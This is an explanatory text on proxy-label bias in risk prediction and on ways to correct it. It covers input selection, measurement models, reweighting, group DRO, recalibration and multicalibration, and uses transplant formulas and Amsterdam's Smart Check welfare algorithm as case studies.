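An organisation that can't get a better label can still choose which inputs the model uses. Engineers usually include every input they have because they assume that extra information either improves predictions or does no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this assumption can be false when the label is a proxy.

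The main example is a court that wants to predict crime but has only arrest records. Two areas might each have 100 frequent and 100 occasional offenders, whose habits stay the same from year to year, but police in the first area make more arrests for the same behaviour.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent offenders arrested in a year | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
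| Occasional offenders arrested in a year | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Of those arrested last year, frequent offenders | 80 of 120 (67%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Of those arrested last year, arrested again this year | 80 of 120 (67%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

If two people were both arrested last year, the one from the more heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to be a frequent offender, because it takes less offending to get arrested there. A model trained on arrests will give this person the higher score if its inputs include the area, even though the other person is more likely to be a frequent offender. If last year's arrest is the only input, the model will give both people the same score, which is closer to the truth.

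The general rule concerns people who are alike on all the other inputs. If, among such people, the extra input goes up with the label but down with the target, or the reverse, the designer should leave it out. The proof of this sign criterion assumes that the input shifts predictions in a straight line, but it follows from a result that needs no such assumption. Let V be the variance that the extra input adds to the predictions for people who are otherwise alike, and let C be the average covariance between those predictions and the target among the same people. Adding the input changes the average squared error, measured against the target, by

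V − 2C

An input reduces the error only if C exceeds half of V. V is never negative, so if C is zero or negative, any input that changes the predictions increases the error.

The running example falls into this last category. Suppose need lasts from year to year, but a person in need may be a heavy user one year and not the next. The service predicts next year's heavy use from last year's, and everyone who was a heavy user last year gets a score of 0.85. If the service adds people's addresses, which reveal their group, those scores become 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, although all of these people have high need. Addresses provide some information about everyone else's need, because unrecorded need is more common in B, but not enough to compensate, so the average squared error against need rises from 0.087 to 0.090.

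Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the synthetic health-cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients.

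A designer can calculate from the data how an input relates to the label, but not how it relates to the target. For crime, the researchers had to simulate the target, using records of 25,918 felony arrests in one American county. Including the area made predictions worse if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to. Nobody knows whether they are more or less likely to reoffend. In other settings, a designer can use an audit sample to estimate how an input relates to the target, even when the sample is too small to train a model. If the errors in the label are random and unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice to include more inputs holds.

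### Treating the target as hidden

Leaving out an input discards any real information it contains. A *measurement model* keeps the input and treats the target as an unknown quantity for each person. One formula describes how the target depends on the inputs, and another describes how the label depends on the target and on circumstances such as access to care.

In the running example, the second formula gives a group's share of labelled people as its base rate multiplied by the chance that the records capture a person in need. For group B, that is 50% × 50% = 25%. If the service knows that its records capture half of the need in B, it can divide 25% by 50% to recover the correct base rate. The service can't work out the capture rate from the labels alone, because a base rate of 25% with perfect records would produce the same data. If it wrongly believed that its records captured 60% of the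 need in B, it would estimate the base rate at 42%.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) explains how to build such models. The models include the missing knowledge as a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. The paper applies this method to the arrest example, with three unknown numbers: α for the direct effect of an area's policing on arrests, β for the relation between area and behaviour, and γ for the effect of behaviour on arrests. The average difference in arrests between areas depends only on the sum α + βγ, so we can't tell from the data whether people in one area offend more or police there arrest more.

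When Mikhaeil and colleagues gave the model priors centred on the true values of β and γ, its predictions were nearly as good as those of a model trained on actual behaviour. This was a generous test, since nobody would know those values in practice. When they gave it the wrong value for β, it again made systematic errors by area. They conclude that any prediction of crime from arrests depends on assumptions that nobody can check. Ordinary models also depend on such assumptions, but these are left unstated.

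Diabetes is a more promising use. Earlier research estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans with the disease. Mikhaeil and colleagues gave each person a hidden severity score. A person has diabetes if the score passes one threshold, but is diagnosed only if it passes a second, which is higher for uninsured people. They set the second threshold to match those undiagnosed rates, then trained the model on diagnoses alone.

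The national survey they used also included blood tests, so they could check the results. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, especially that of uninsured people. The measurement model was well calibrated for both insured and uninsured people. Overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, but a model trained on the blood tests themselves did no better. The method worked because someone had already measured how many cases doctors miss in each group. An audit sample is meant to provide this measurement.

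### A kidney formula and a liver formula

Two recent changes to American transplant policy seem to contradict each other. One removed race from a formula, and the other added sex to a different formula. Both formulas use creatinine, a waste product that muscles release into the blood and kidneys remove. A high level suggests that the kidneys are working poorly, but the level also depends on how much muscle a person has.

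Doctors use creatinine to estimate the glomerular filtration rate, which is how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Older equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. This delayed the start of their waiting time for a kidney, because patients who aren't on dialysis begin to accrue it only when their estimate falls to 20 millilitres a minute. In July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned equations that include race. In January 2023 it began to backdate the waiting time of Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race term. Hospitals had to document this earlier eligibility with old test results, according to the SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients.

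A score called MELD ranks patients waiting for a liver transplant by their risk of dying within three months. The score rises with creatinine, but women tend to have less muscle than men, so they have less creatinine when their kidneys are equally weak. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, cite an estimate that the earlier version understated women's risk by up to 2.4 points on a scale from 6 to 40. MELD 3.0, in use since July 2023, gives every woman an extra 1.33 points and limits how much creatinine can add to anyone's score.

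A rule against using group membership would support the kidney change and forbid the liver change. A rule that estimates should match the measured quantity in every group would support the liver change but count against the kidney change. Coots and colleagues point out that researchers included the race term to calibrate the estimates, and that estimates without it typically put Black patients' kidney function too low. A rule that favours whichever group has worse access would support both changes. But doctors also use the kidney estimate to diagnose disease and choose drugs, so an estimate that is too low may get a Black patient onto the waiting list sooner but also lead to unnecessary treatment.

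The principle that fits both cases best is to measure whatever the group term stands in for, and to keep the term only while that can't be measured and the group's members are better off with it. For kidney function, researchers have found that an equation using cystatin C, another substance in the blood, instead of race is approximately calibrated for Black and other patients. By the same reasoning, the sex term in MELD 3.0 is a stopgap, and Di Napoli and colleagues suggest replacing creatinine with a better estimate of kidney function. The transplant network's ban is harder to justify on this principle, because the ban allows any equation without race, even one without cystatin C.

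Supporters of the ban also argue that race terms encourage doctors to treat race as a biological fact. Coots and colleagues accept that this may be a real harm, which someone has to weigh against the benefit of better estimates. That benefit can be small. In their diabetes screening example, removing race from the model left 94% of people with the same recommendation. Most of the others were close to the threshold, where screening makes little difference either way. Including race improved the overall benefit of screening by only 0.2%.

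Accuracy can't be the only criterion either. Liver patients aged 65 or over had 3.5 times the risk of death of those aged 18 to 35, so Di Napoli and colleagues want the score to include age. That would give more livers to older patients. Whether it would be an improvement depends on whether the target is the risk of dying without a transplant or the years of life a transplant would add.

### Effects on patients

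The measured effect of the kidney policy comes from the backdating. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received a median of 1.7 years of extra waiting time. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the policy began and found that the rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, while the rate for everyone else didn't change significantly (HealthDay, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 7,484 of the candidates with extra time had received a kidney by the end of the study, and that white patients still had the highest transplant rate.

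The policy missed many of the people it was meant for. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. 109 gained waiting time, but 104 lacked the old laboratory results the policy required. Patients who saw few doctors before their kidneys failed are probably the least likely to have such records, so the correction shares some of the weakness of a label that depends on access to care.

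The first results for MELD 3.0 were encouraging. *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*, from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, reported that women's share of transplants rose from 37.0% to 41.7%, although their share of new registrations also rose, from 40.1% to 43.4%. The proportion of women who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from 14.4% to 9.1%. For men it fell from 9.9% to 7.7%, partly because more livers became available. An SRTR analysis found that transplant rates for men and women had become equal.

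Later studies are less favourable. A study of more than 60,000 candidates, discussed by HCPLive (2026), found that the advantage women had in organ offers and transplants after the change later faded, and the odds returned to their earlier level. Di Napoli and colleagues estimated that 180-day survival on the waiting list was 92.9% for women and 93.9% for men before the change, and 92.3% and 92.8% afterwards. They conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the gap. The gap in their estimates is somewhat smaller after the change, but the margins of error are too wide to say whether it really shrank.

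Obstacles other than the score may be part of the explanation. Many women are too small for a liver from the average donor. Women also receive fewer of the extra points that the system gives for conditions such as liver cancer, which is more common in men. Even a formula that measured every patient's risk perfectly would not solve either problem.

### The objection that every new label is also a proxy

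A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. The diabetes figures suggest that this label will also make people with poor access to care look healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues say that health has no single, precise measure. A hospital wants to know how much each patient would benefit from the programme, which is not quite the same as how healthy the patient is, so the researchers had to assume that the sickest patients would benefit most.

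Choosing a target closer to the benefit can even bring the bias back. Some lung cancer models predict how many years of life a patient would gain from screening, instead of the chance of cancer. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, which researchers attribute to differences in social conditions such as income. These models may therefore give Black patients lower priority because of disadvantages unrelated to lung health.

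A new label only has to be better than the old one, and an organisation can often test whether it is. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with diagnoses and also with blood pressure and laboratory results, which have different sources of error, and found the same pattern. The service in the running example can do something similar with a postal questionnaire. If group B lives far from the office, distance will reduce its recorded use of the service but shouldn't affect the questionnaire. If the problem is language, the questionnaire may miss the same people as before. When several labels with different faults select roughly the same people, the service has good reason to trust them. When they disagree, an audit sample can show which is closest to need, provided that the service has defined need.

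Switching to a different target helps much less when every available label has the same source. Arrests and convictions both leave out crimes that nobody reported, so a court that switches from predicting one to predicting the other keeps the bias caused by unreported crime.

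## Reweighting the training data

An organisation that has no better label can still change how much each case counts in training. Reweighting multiplies each case's loss by a number, without changing the labels or inputs, so a case with a weight of 2 has as much influence as two identical cases. It works with most kinds of training data, including the human preferences used to train language models.

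Designers reweight data to remove a statistical link between group and label, to undo label bias, or to stop a large group from dominating the average. Weights that achieve one of these aims can work against another. The methods below all require the designer to know each training case's group, though other methods try to work without this information.

### Breaking the link between group and label

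Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start with data in which one group has the favourable label less often than another. They work out how common each combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and divide that by how common it actually is:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

In the running example, 20% of all people are in group B and 41% of all people have been heavy users. If group and label were unrelated, 8.2% of all people would be heavy users in group B. The real figure is 5%, so each heavy user in group B gets a weight of 8.2/5, or 1.64.

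| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, heavy use | 360 | 0.91 | 328 |
| Group A, no heavy use | 440 | 1.07 | 472 |
| Group B, heavy use | 50 | 1.64 | 82 |
| Group B, no heavy use | 150 | 0.79 | 118 |

The weighted groups still have 800 and 200 members, but now 41% of each has the label. The formula requires only a few counts, and existing software such as AIF360's *Reweighing* module implements it.

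Equal rates in the weighted data don't guarantee equal rates in the model's predictions. Weights make a difference only when a model can't fit every case. The service's original model predicts heavy use without error, so its loss is zero under any weights, and reweighting doesn't change it. Reweighting does change the earlier model that uses need and group but not past use. For people with high need, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.88 in A and rises from 0.5 to 0.68 in B. A threshold of 0.6 no longer excludes everyone in B, but a threshold of 0.7 still does.

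Kamiran and Calders also found that reweighting left part of the gap. They trained models on American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, by 16.5 percentage points, and deleting the column for sex made no real difference. Reweighting narrowed such gaps, but two related methods generally offered a better balance between the gap and accuracy. "Massaging" changes the labels of borderline cases, while preferential sampling duplicates or deletes them. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%.

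In the running example, the weighted rate of 41% is too low for both groups, because the formula preserves the overall share of people with the label. The two groups' rates should be equal, but only because need is equally common in both. Suppose that 60% of group B had high need and the records still captured half of it. Then 60 people in B would have the label, the overall share would be 42%, and the formula would give both groups a weighted rate of 42%, even though need was 10 points more common in B.

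The formula can also create a bias where there was none. If about 28% of group B had high need and the records captured 90% of that need, as they do in group A, the labels and weights would be the same as in the original example. The weights would then exaggerate B's need relative to A's.

Kamiran and Calders acknowledge assuming that the groups don't really differ. They describe a survey in which each researcher visits the hospitals of one region, and one researcher is quicker than the others to record that a patient is anxious. Anyone who removes the differences between regions assumes that they come from the researchers, not the patients. This assumption isn't necessary if equal selection is itself the goal. For example, a bank might find that ethnicity helps it predict who can borrow from relatives to keep up a mortgage. Kamiran and Calders consider this use of ethnicity unacceptable,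 even though it would make the bank's predictions more accurate.

In the running example, the assumption would lead massaging to introduce errors. To equalise the groups, the service would have to label 32 more people in B as heavy users and remove the label from 32 people in A. At best, the 32 people in B would all be among the 50 whose need went unrecorded. But everyone in A with the label has high need, so the service would replace 32 correct labels with wrong ones. Reweighting has a similar effect on A because it reduces the influence of 360 correct labels.

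### Undoing label bias

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to recover the labels that an unbiased process would have produced. They assume that the recorded labels came from someone who wanted to be accurate but was biased against a group, perhaps unconsciously. Under this assumption, the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they can be while still showing a given amount of bias. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It also assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion, which for demographic parity means equal base rates across groups.

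Under these assumptions, the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group. If the factor is one half, someone whose true chance of the label is 50% (odds of 1 to 1) gets it 33% of the time (odds of 1 to 2), while someone whose true chance is 99% still gets it 98% of the time. The bias mainly affects doubtful cases. A designer can reverse it by giving the group's positive cases twice the weight of its negative ones. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the reweighted cases is then equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people become more common in the data and others less common.

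Since nobody knows the factor in advance, their algorithm searches for it. For each group it keeps a number λ, which starts at zero. If the groups don't overlap, the weights are

positive cases: e^λ / (1 + e^λ)

negative cases: 1 / (1 + e^λ)

The algorithm trains a model and compares its selection rate for the group with its overall selection rate. If the group's rate is too low, the algorithm raises λ in proportion to the shortfall, which makes positive cases count for more and negative cases for less. It then retrains the model and repeats. Kamiran and Calders calculate their weights once from the data, whereas this method keeps adjusting its weights in response to the model's predictions.

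The running example doesn't fit the assumption, because everyone with high need in B has a 50% chance of going unrecorded, however obvious the need is. Jiang and Nachum's imaginary labeller would never miss an obvious case. The assumption is plausible when a prejudiced manager marks down borderline candidates, but much less plausible when an office is too far away for people to visit.

Even so, the method can tolerate some departure from the assumption. In one experiment, Jiang and Nachum took MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and changed a random fifth of the training labels to "2", including those of clear digits. A model trained on these labels classified 88.2% of the test digits correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% achieved with correct labels. But the researchers had given the algorithm the true proportion of twos, 10%, as a target for its predictions,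 and an organisation with biased labels usually doesn't know the true proportion.

They also compared the method with ordinary training and two other corrections on five standard fairness datasets, using four criteria. Reweighting gave the smallest gap between groups in 15 of the 20 comparisons. When they aimed for demographic parity on data about crime in American communities, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. However, they could measure accuracy only against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, some of the additional errors may be correct predictions, and they can't tell how many from this experiment.

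### Protecting a small group from the average

Weights can also help a group that loses out because it is small. Suppose the service's labels are now accurate, and it has to choose between two models.

| | Loss in A (80% of people) | Loss in B (20% of people) | Average loss | Loss in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Second model | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.204 | 0.22 |

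Ordinary training leads to the first model, and a worst-group objective leads to the second. The best-known method of this kind is *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, which looks for the model with the smallest value of

max(loss in A, loss in B)

Giving B a larger fixed weight would also work here. The second model has the lower weighted average once B's weight exceeds about 36% of the total. But the designer may not know how large the weight must be, and sometimes no fixed weight is enough. Suppose three models have losses of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 0.6 and 0.6 in the two groups. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But with any weights, one of the first two has a weighted average of 0.5 or less, so minimizing a weighted average never selects the third. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) prove in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*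 that suitable fixed weights exist for certain simple models with convex losses, but may not exist for neural networks.

Their algorithm changes the weights during training. At each step, it measures the loss on some training cases from one group and multiplies that group's weight by e^(step size × loss). It rescales the weights to add up to one, then adjusts the model, with a larger adjustment for cases from groups with larger weights. If groups A and B each start with a weight of 50% and have losses of 0.10 and 0.40, one update for each group with a step size of 1 raises B's weight to 57%. B's weight keeps rising as long as its loss is higher than A's.

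Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading clue gives the right answer in most cases. The first was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The second was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs that included very few blond men. The third was to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, where words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction. The table gives the accuracy for the group with the worst result.

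| Task | Ordinary training | Fixed weights that count every group equally | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO reduced average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Fixed weights did nearly as well as group DRO on the two sets of pictures but worse than ordinary training on the sentences, apparently because they gave too much weight to the rarest group.

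Group DRO achieved these results only with strong *regularisation*, that is, preventing a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by ending training early. With the usual settings, the worst-group accuracy for hair colour was 41.1% under both ordinary training and group DRO. The networks had enough capacity to memorise every training picture, so the training loss was close to zero in all groups, even those with poor accuracy on new pictures. Reweighting the groups therefore had almost no effect.

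A small group's training loss is also likely to understate its loss on new cases. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the designer chooses. With one form of regularisation, this raised worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures from 84.6% to 90.5% but reduced average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### When the small group's labels are biased

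Methods that give more weight to a small group also give more weight to its labels. Suppose the service's model has data on need, but its inputs reveal neither past use nor group. Ordinary training gives everyone with high need a score of 0.82, as the first section showed. Weighting the two groups equally lowers the score to 0.70, halfway between the 90% of need that the records capture in A and the 50% they capture in B. A worst-group objective based on squared error lowers it to 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would then exclude everyone, including the people in B whom the service wanted to help.

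The objective produces this result because a group's loss is high both when the model serves the group badly and when its labels are unreliable. A designer who wants to protect a small group this way therefore needs to check the group's labels first.

Collecting more cases from the group carries a similar risk. Ceccon and colleagues ran experiments in which they flipped a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, then tested the effect of leaving that group out of the training data. In a task predicting high incomes, removing unmarried people made the gap in true positive rates 13 percentage points smaller (standard deviation 6). On chest X-rays, removing women made the gap 3 points larger (standard deviation 3). In a set of German loan records, removing younger applicants made it 9 points smaller (standard deviation 17). The evidence that adding mislabelled cases can do harm is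 strong for some datasets and weak for others.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using these results to justify leaving disadvantaged groups out of datasets. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data on such groups first to test models, because it can reveal a problem but often changes little when used for training.

They also propose a *data bias profile*, a summary of a dataset that someone can calculate without an audit sample. It has three parts:

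- The difference between the groups' shares of the data, which is 60 percentage points in the running example.
- How much better a model trained on the labels can separate positive from negative cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. A large difference may be a sign of label bias.
- How accurately the other inputs predict group membership.

When the researchers added each kind of bias to their datasets, the corresponding measure usually rose and the other two stayed about the same. The profile was also somewhat useful for choosing a correction. In the income data, where other inputs predicted marital status almost perfectly, deleting the input most closely related to marital status greatly reduced the gap between married and unmarried people. In employment data where race was less closely related to the other inputs, deleting the most closely related one had hardly any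 effect.

The measure of label bias is the least reliable part. It barely changed in response to altered labels in the COMPAS data. In the running example it would be zero, because a model can predict heavy use perfectly in both groups. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from data that reflects a real difference between groups.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

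In one well-documented case, Amsterdam reweighted the training data for Smart Check, an algorithm it developed to screen welfare applications. The city's caseworkers pass applications they find suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing. Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that the city could investigate fewer people, find a higher proportion of real problems and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

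The city shared its code and documents with Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and ran the newsroom's tests on data that it couldn't release. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, labeled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56.

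The city chose to equalise what it called the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. This differs from the false positive rate. The city reasoned that an unnecessary investigation is a burden that every group should bear equally.

#### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts checked the flagged ones again without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. Caseworkers, whose own choices the city also tested, instead wrongly selected women more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others.

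The size and direction of the model's bias depended on the measure, as the results for nationality show.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

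On the last measure, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants more. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data counted as investigation worthy. Because these base rates were so far apart, the city could not have equalised all these measures with an imperfect model.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applications labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. Among the remaining applications, it did the reverse. Kamiran and Calders's formula has the same effect when non-Western applicants are labelled investigation worthy more often. In new tests, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share.

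The gap between men and women, which the city hadn't tried to correct, persisted. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. The nationality gap among flagged people, the last measure in the table, also grew substantially. Weights based on one characteristic change the mix of every other characteristic in the training data. *FairWASP* (2023), a later method, is designed to limit such side effects by choosing weights that keep the data as close as possible to the original.

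Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had objected that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The city's Participation Council, which includes people who receive benefits, wanted the project stopped. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

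#### The pilot

The city then piloted the model on real applications in 2023. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

Neither claim held up in the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch people more likely than non-Dutch people. The model led to more investigations than before, and they were about as likely as before to be justified. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

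#### Why the bias reversed

Lighthouse Reports considers the cause of the failure hard to identify, but it has a good explanation for the excess flags. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such data will score ordinary applicants too high, and the city could have corrected this by raising the threshold. The high share of labelled cases doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

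Reweighting may have overcorrected. The training data contained only people someone had already decided to investigate. If nationality and the label were less closely related among ordinary applicants, weights that were right for the training data would have been too strong in the pilot, and the model would have wrongly flagged Dutch people more often. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the bias between men and women also reversed, and the city had not reweighted by sex. In the earlier tests, the reweighted model was still biased against men.

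Something else must therefore have differed between the tests and the pilot. The applicants may have been different. The staff who checked the flagged cases may also have applied different standards, which would have affected the results because a flag counted as "wrong" only if they judged it so. If they were quicker to confirm suspicions about men or foreigners, women and Dutch people would have appeared to suffer more wrong flags. The city had no independent measure of which applications deserved an investigation, so its data can't settle this.

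Chance may also have played a part. In a pilot with 800 men and 800 women, for example, a 22% higher rate of wrongful flags among women could easily be a coincidence if one man in ten was wrongly flagged, but that would be unlikely if it was one man in four. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model, which would have made it easier to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

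De Zwart doubts that a city should use data on past behaviour to judge what its residents will do, so he thinks more testing would not have addressed the main problem. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, is uneasy about the city's decision to stop the pilot because it went back to relying on caseworkers, whose choices its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

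## Recalibrating scores and adjusting thresholds

An organisation can correct a trained model's scores, or how it uses them, without retraining the model or knowing how it works, so it can do this even with a model bought from a supplier. Recalibration maps each score to a new value that matches an outcome, which changes what a score means. Group thresholds keep the scores but give each group its own cut-off, which changes whom the organisation selects at a given score.

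### Recalibrating to the wrong outcome

To recalibrate a model, an engineer takes cases that the model wasn't trained on and fits a curve that maps their scores to their outcomes. In *Platt scaling*, a common method, the curve is S-shaped and has two adjustable parameters.

Recalibrating to the proxy label leaves the bias in place and can make the result worse. The earlier model, which has data on need but none on past use or group, gives everyone with high need a score of 0.82, so a threshold of 0.6 selects all of them. If the service recalibrates each group's scores against heavy use, people with high need get 0.90 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and the same threshold excludes everyone in B. The new scores would pass a test of calibration by group, because the service would run that test on the same records. The service can recalibrate to need only if it has an audit sample.

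### Dividing by the recording rate

Call the share of people with high need who have the label the *recording rate*. It is 90% in A and 50% in B. Suppose the service has a model that sees group membership and some imperfect signs of need, and that correctly estimates each person's chance of being a heavy user. Since only people with high need are heavy users,

chance of heavy use = chance of high need × recording rate

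The service can therefore divide each score by the group's recording rate to get the chance of high need.

| | Person in A | Person in B |
|---|---|---|
| Original score (chance of heavy use) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Recording rate | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Corrected score (chance of high need) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The correction reverses their order. The person in B is less likely to turn up in the records but more likely to need help.

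Dividing a group's scores by its recording rate corrects them only if recording depends on need and group alone. Suppose half of group B lives near the office, where the records capture 90% of high need, and half lives far away, where they capture 10%. The average for the group is 50%. If the model uses distance as an input, two people who each have a 50% chance of high need, one from each half, will get scores of 0.45 and 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 turns these into 0.90 and 0.10, even though the two people are equally likely to have high need.

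Dividing B's scores by 0.5 assumes that the records capture half of the need in B whatever a person's other characteristics. If so, nobody in B can have more than a 50% chance of being a heavy user, and a higher score can show that the assumption is wrong. The service's original model, which reproduces the label exactly, gives some people in B a score of 1, and dividing that by 0.5 would give them an impossible 200% chance of high need.

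Whether a case is recorded may also depend on its severity. If doctors mostly miss the milder cases of a disease, no single recording rate fits everyone in a group, and the organisation needs a model of severity like the one Mikhaeil and colleagues built for diabetes.

### How many cases to audit

Suppose the service audits 40 randomly chosen people in group B. It should find about 20 with high need, of whom about 10 should have the label, giving the correct recording rate of 50%. But by chance, the number with the label could easily be 7 or 13. The service would then estimate the rate at 35% or 65%, and would correct the score of the person in B from 0.30 to 0.86 or 0.46. At 0.46, that person would again rank below the person in A.

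The service can get a better estimate from 40 audits by auditing only people without the label, because it already knows that everyone with the label has high need. It should find about 13 people with high need, which implies about 50 hidden cases among the 150 unlabelled people in B. If it finds 9 or 17 by chance, the estimated recording rate is 60% or 44%, and the corrected score is 0.50 or 0.68, respectively. The estimate is still imprecise, but much less so than before. With either design, halving the error takes about four times as many audits.

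Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, recalibrate scores when only some true cases are labelled and everyone else's status is unknown. To estimate how many true cases have scores in a given range, they multiply the total number of true cases by the share of labelled cases whose scores fall in that range. They then compare this estimate with the number the scores predict. The organisation must know the base rate from another source, such as a survey, and the labelled cases must be a representative sample of all true cases.

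In the running example, the labelled people aren't a fair sample of the whole population. Only 50 of the 410, or 12%, are in B. If the service knew that 500 people had high need and applied the method to both groups together, it would estimate that 61 of them were in B, when the true number is 100. It would instead have to apply the method to each group separately, using that group's own base rate.

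Futami and Ishida tested the method on four tabular datasets, a set of face images and a set of online comments. Their estimates of calibration error were mostly close to those from complete labels. However, they created the incomplete labels themselves, so they knew their assumptions about the missing labels were at least roughly right. An organisation with real records doesn't know this. A version of Platt scaling adapted to incomplete labels often worked as well as their more elaborate correction.

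### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for a group and still fail people within it, as the example of the bank that scored applicants by postcode showed. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed *multicalibration* to prevent this. Multicalibration requires a score to be approximately calibrated for every subgroup on a long list, such as every group definable with four attributes, and the subgroups may overlap.

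An engineer can't simply recalibrate one group after another when the groups overlap. For example, the listed subgroups might be "group B" and "older people". Of 300 people who all have a score of 0.40, 100 are older people in B, 100 are younger people in B, and 100 are older people in A.

| | Older, in B | Younger, in B | Older, in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with high need | 60% | 40% | 40% |
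| Starting score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After correcting group B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| After correcting older people | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| After repeating until both are right | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| After adding "older people in B" to the list | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The procedure has three steps:

1. Find a subgroup on the list whose average score differs from its average outcome by more than a set tolerance. Here group B averages 0.40, but 50% of its members have high need.
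2. Add the difference to the score of everyone in that subgroup, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.
3. Check the list again, and repeat until no subgroup is off by more than the tolerance.

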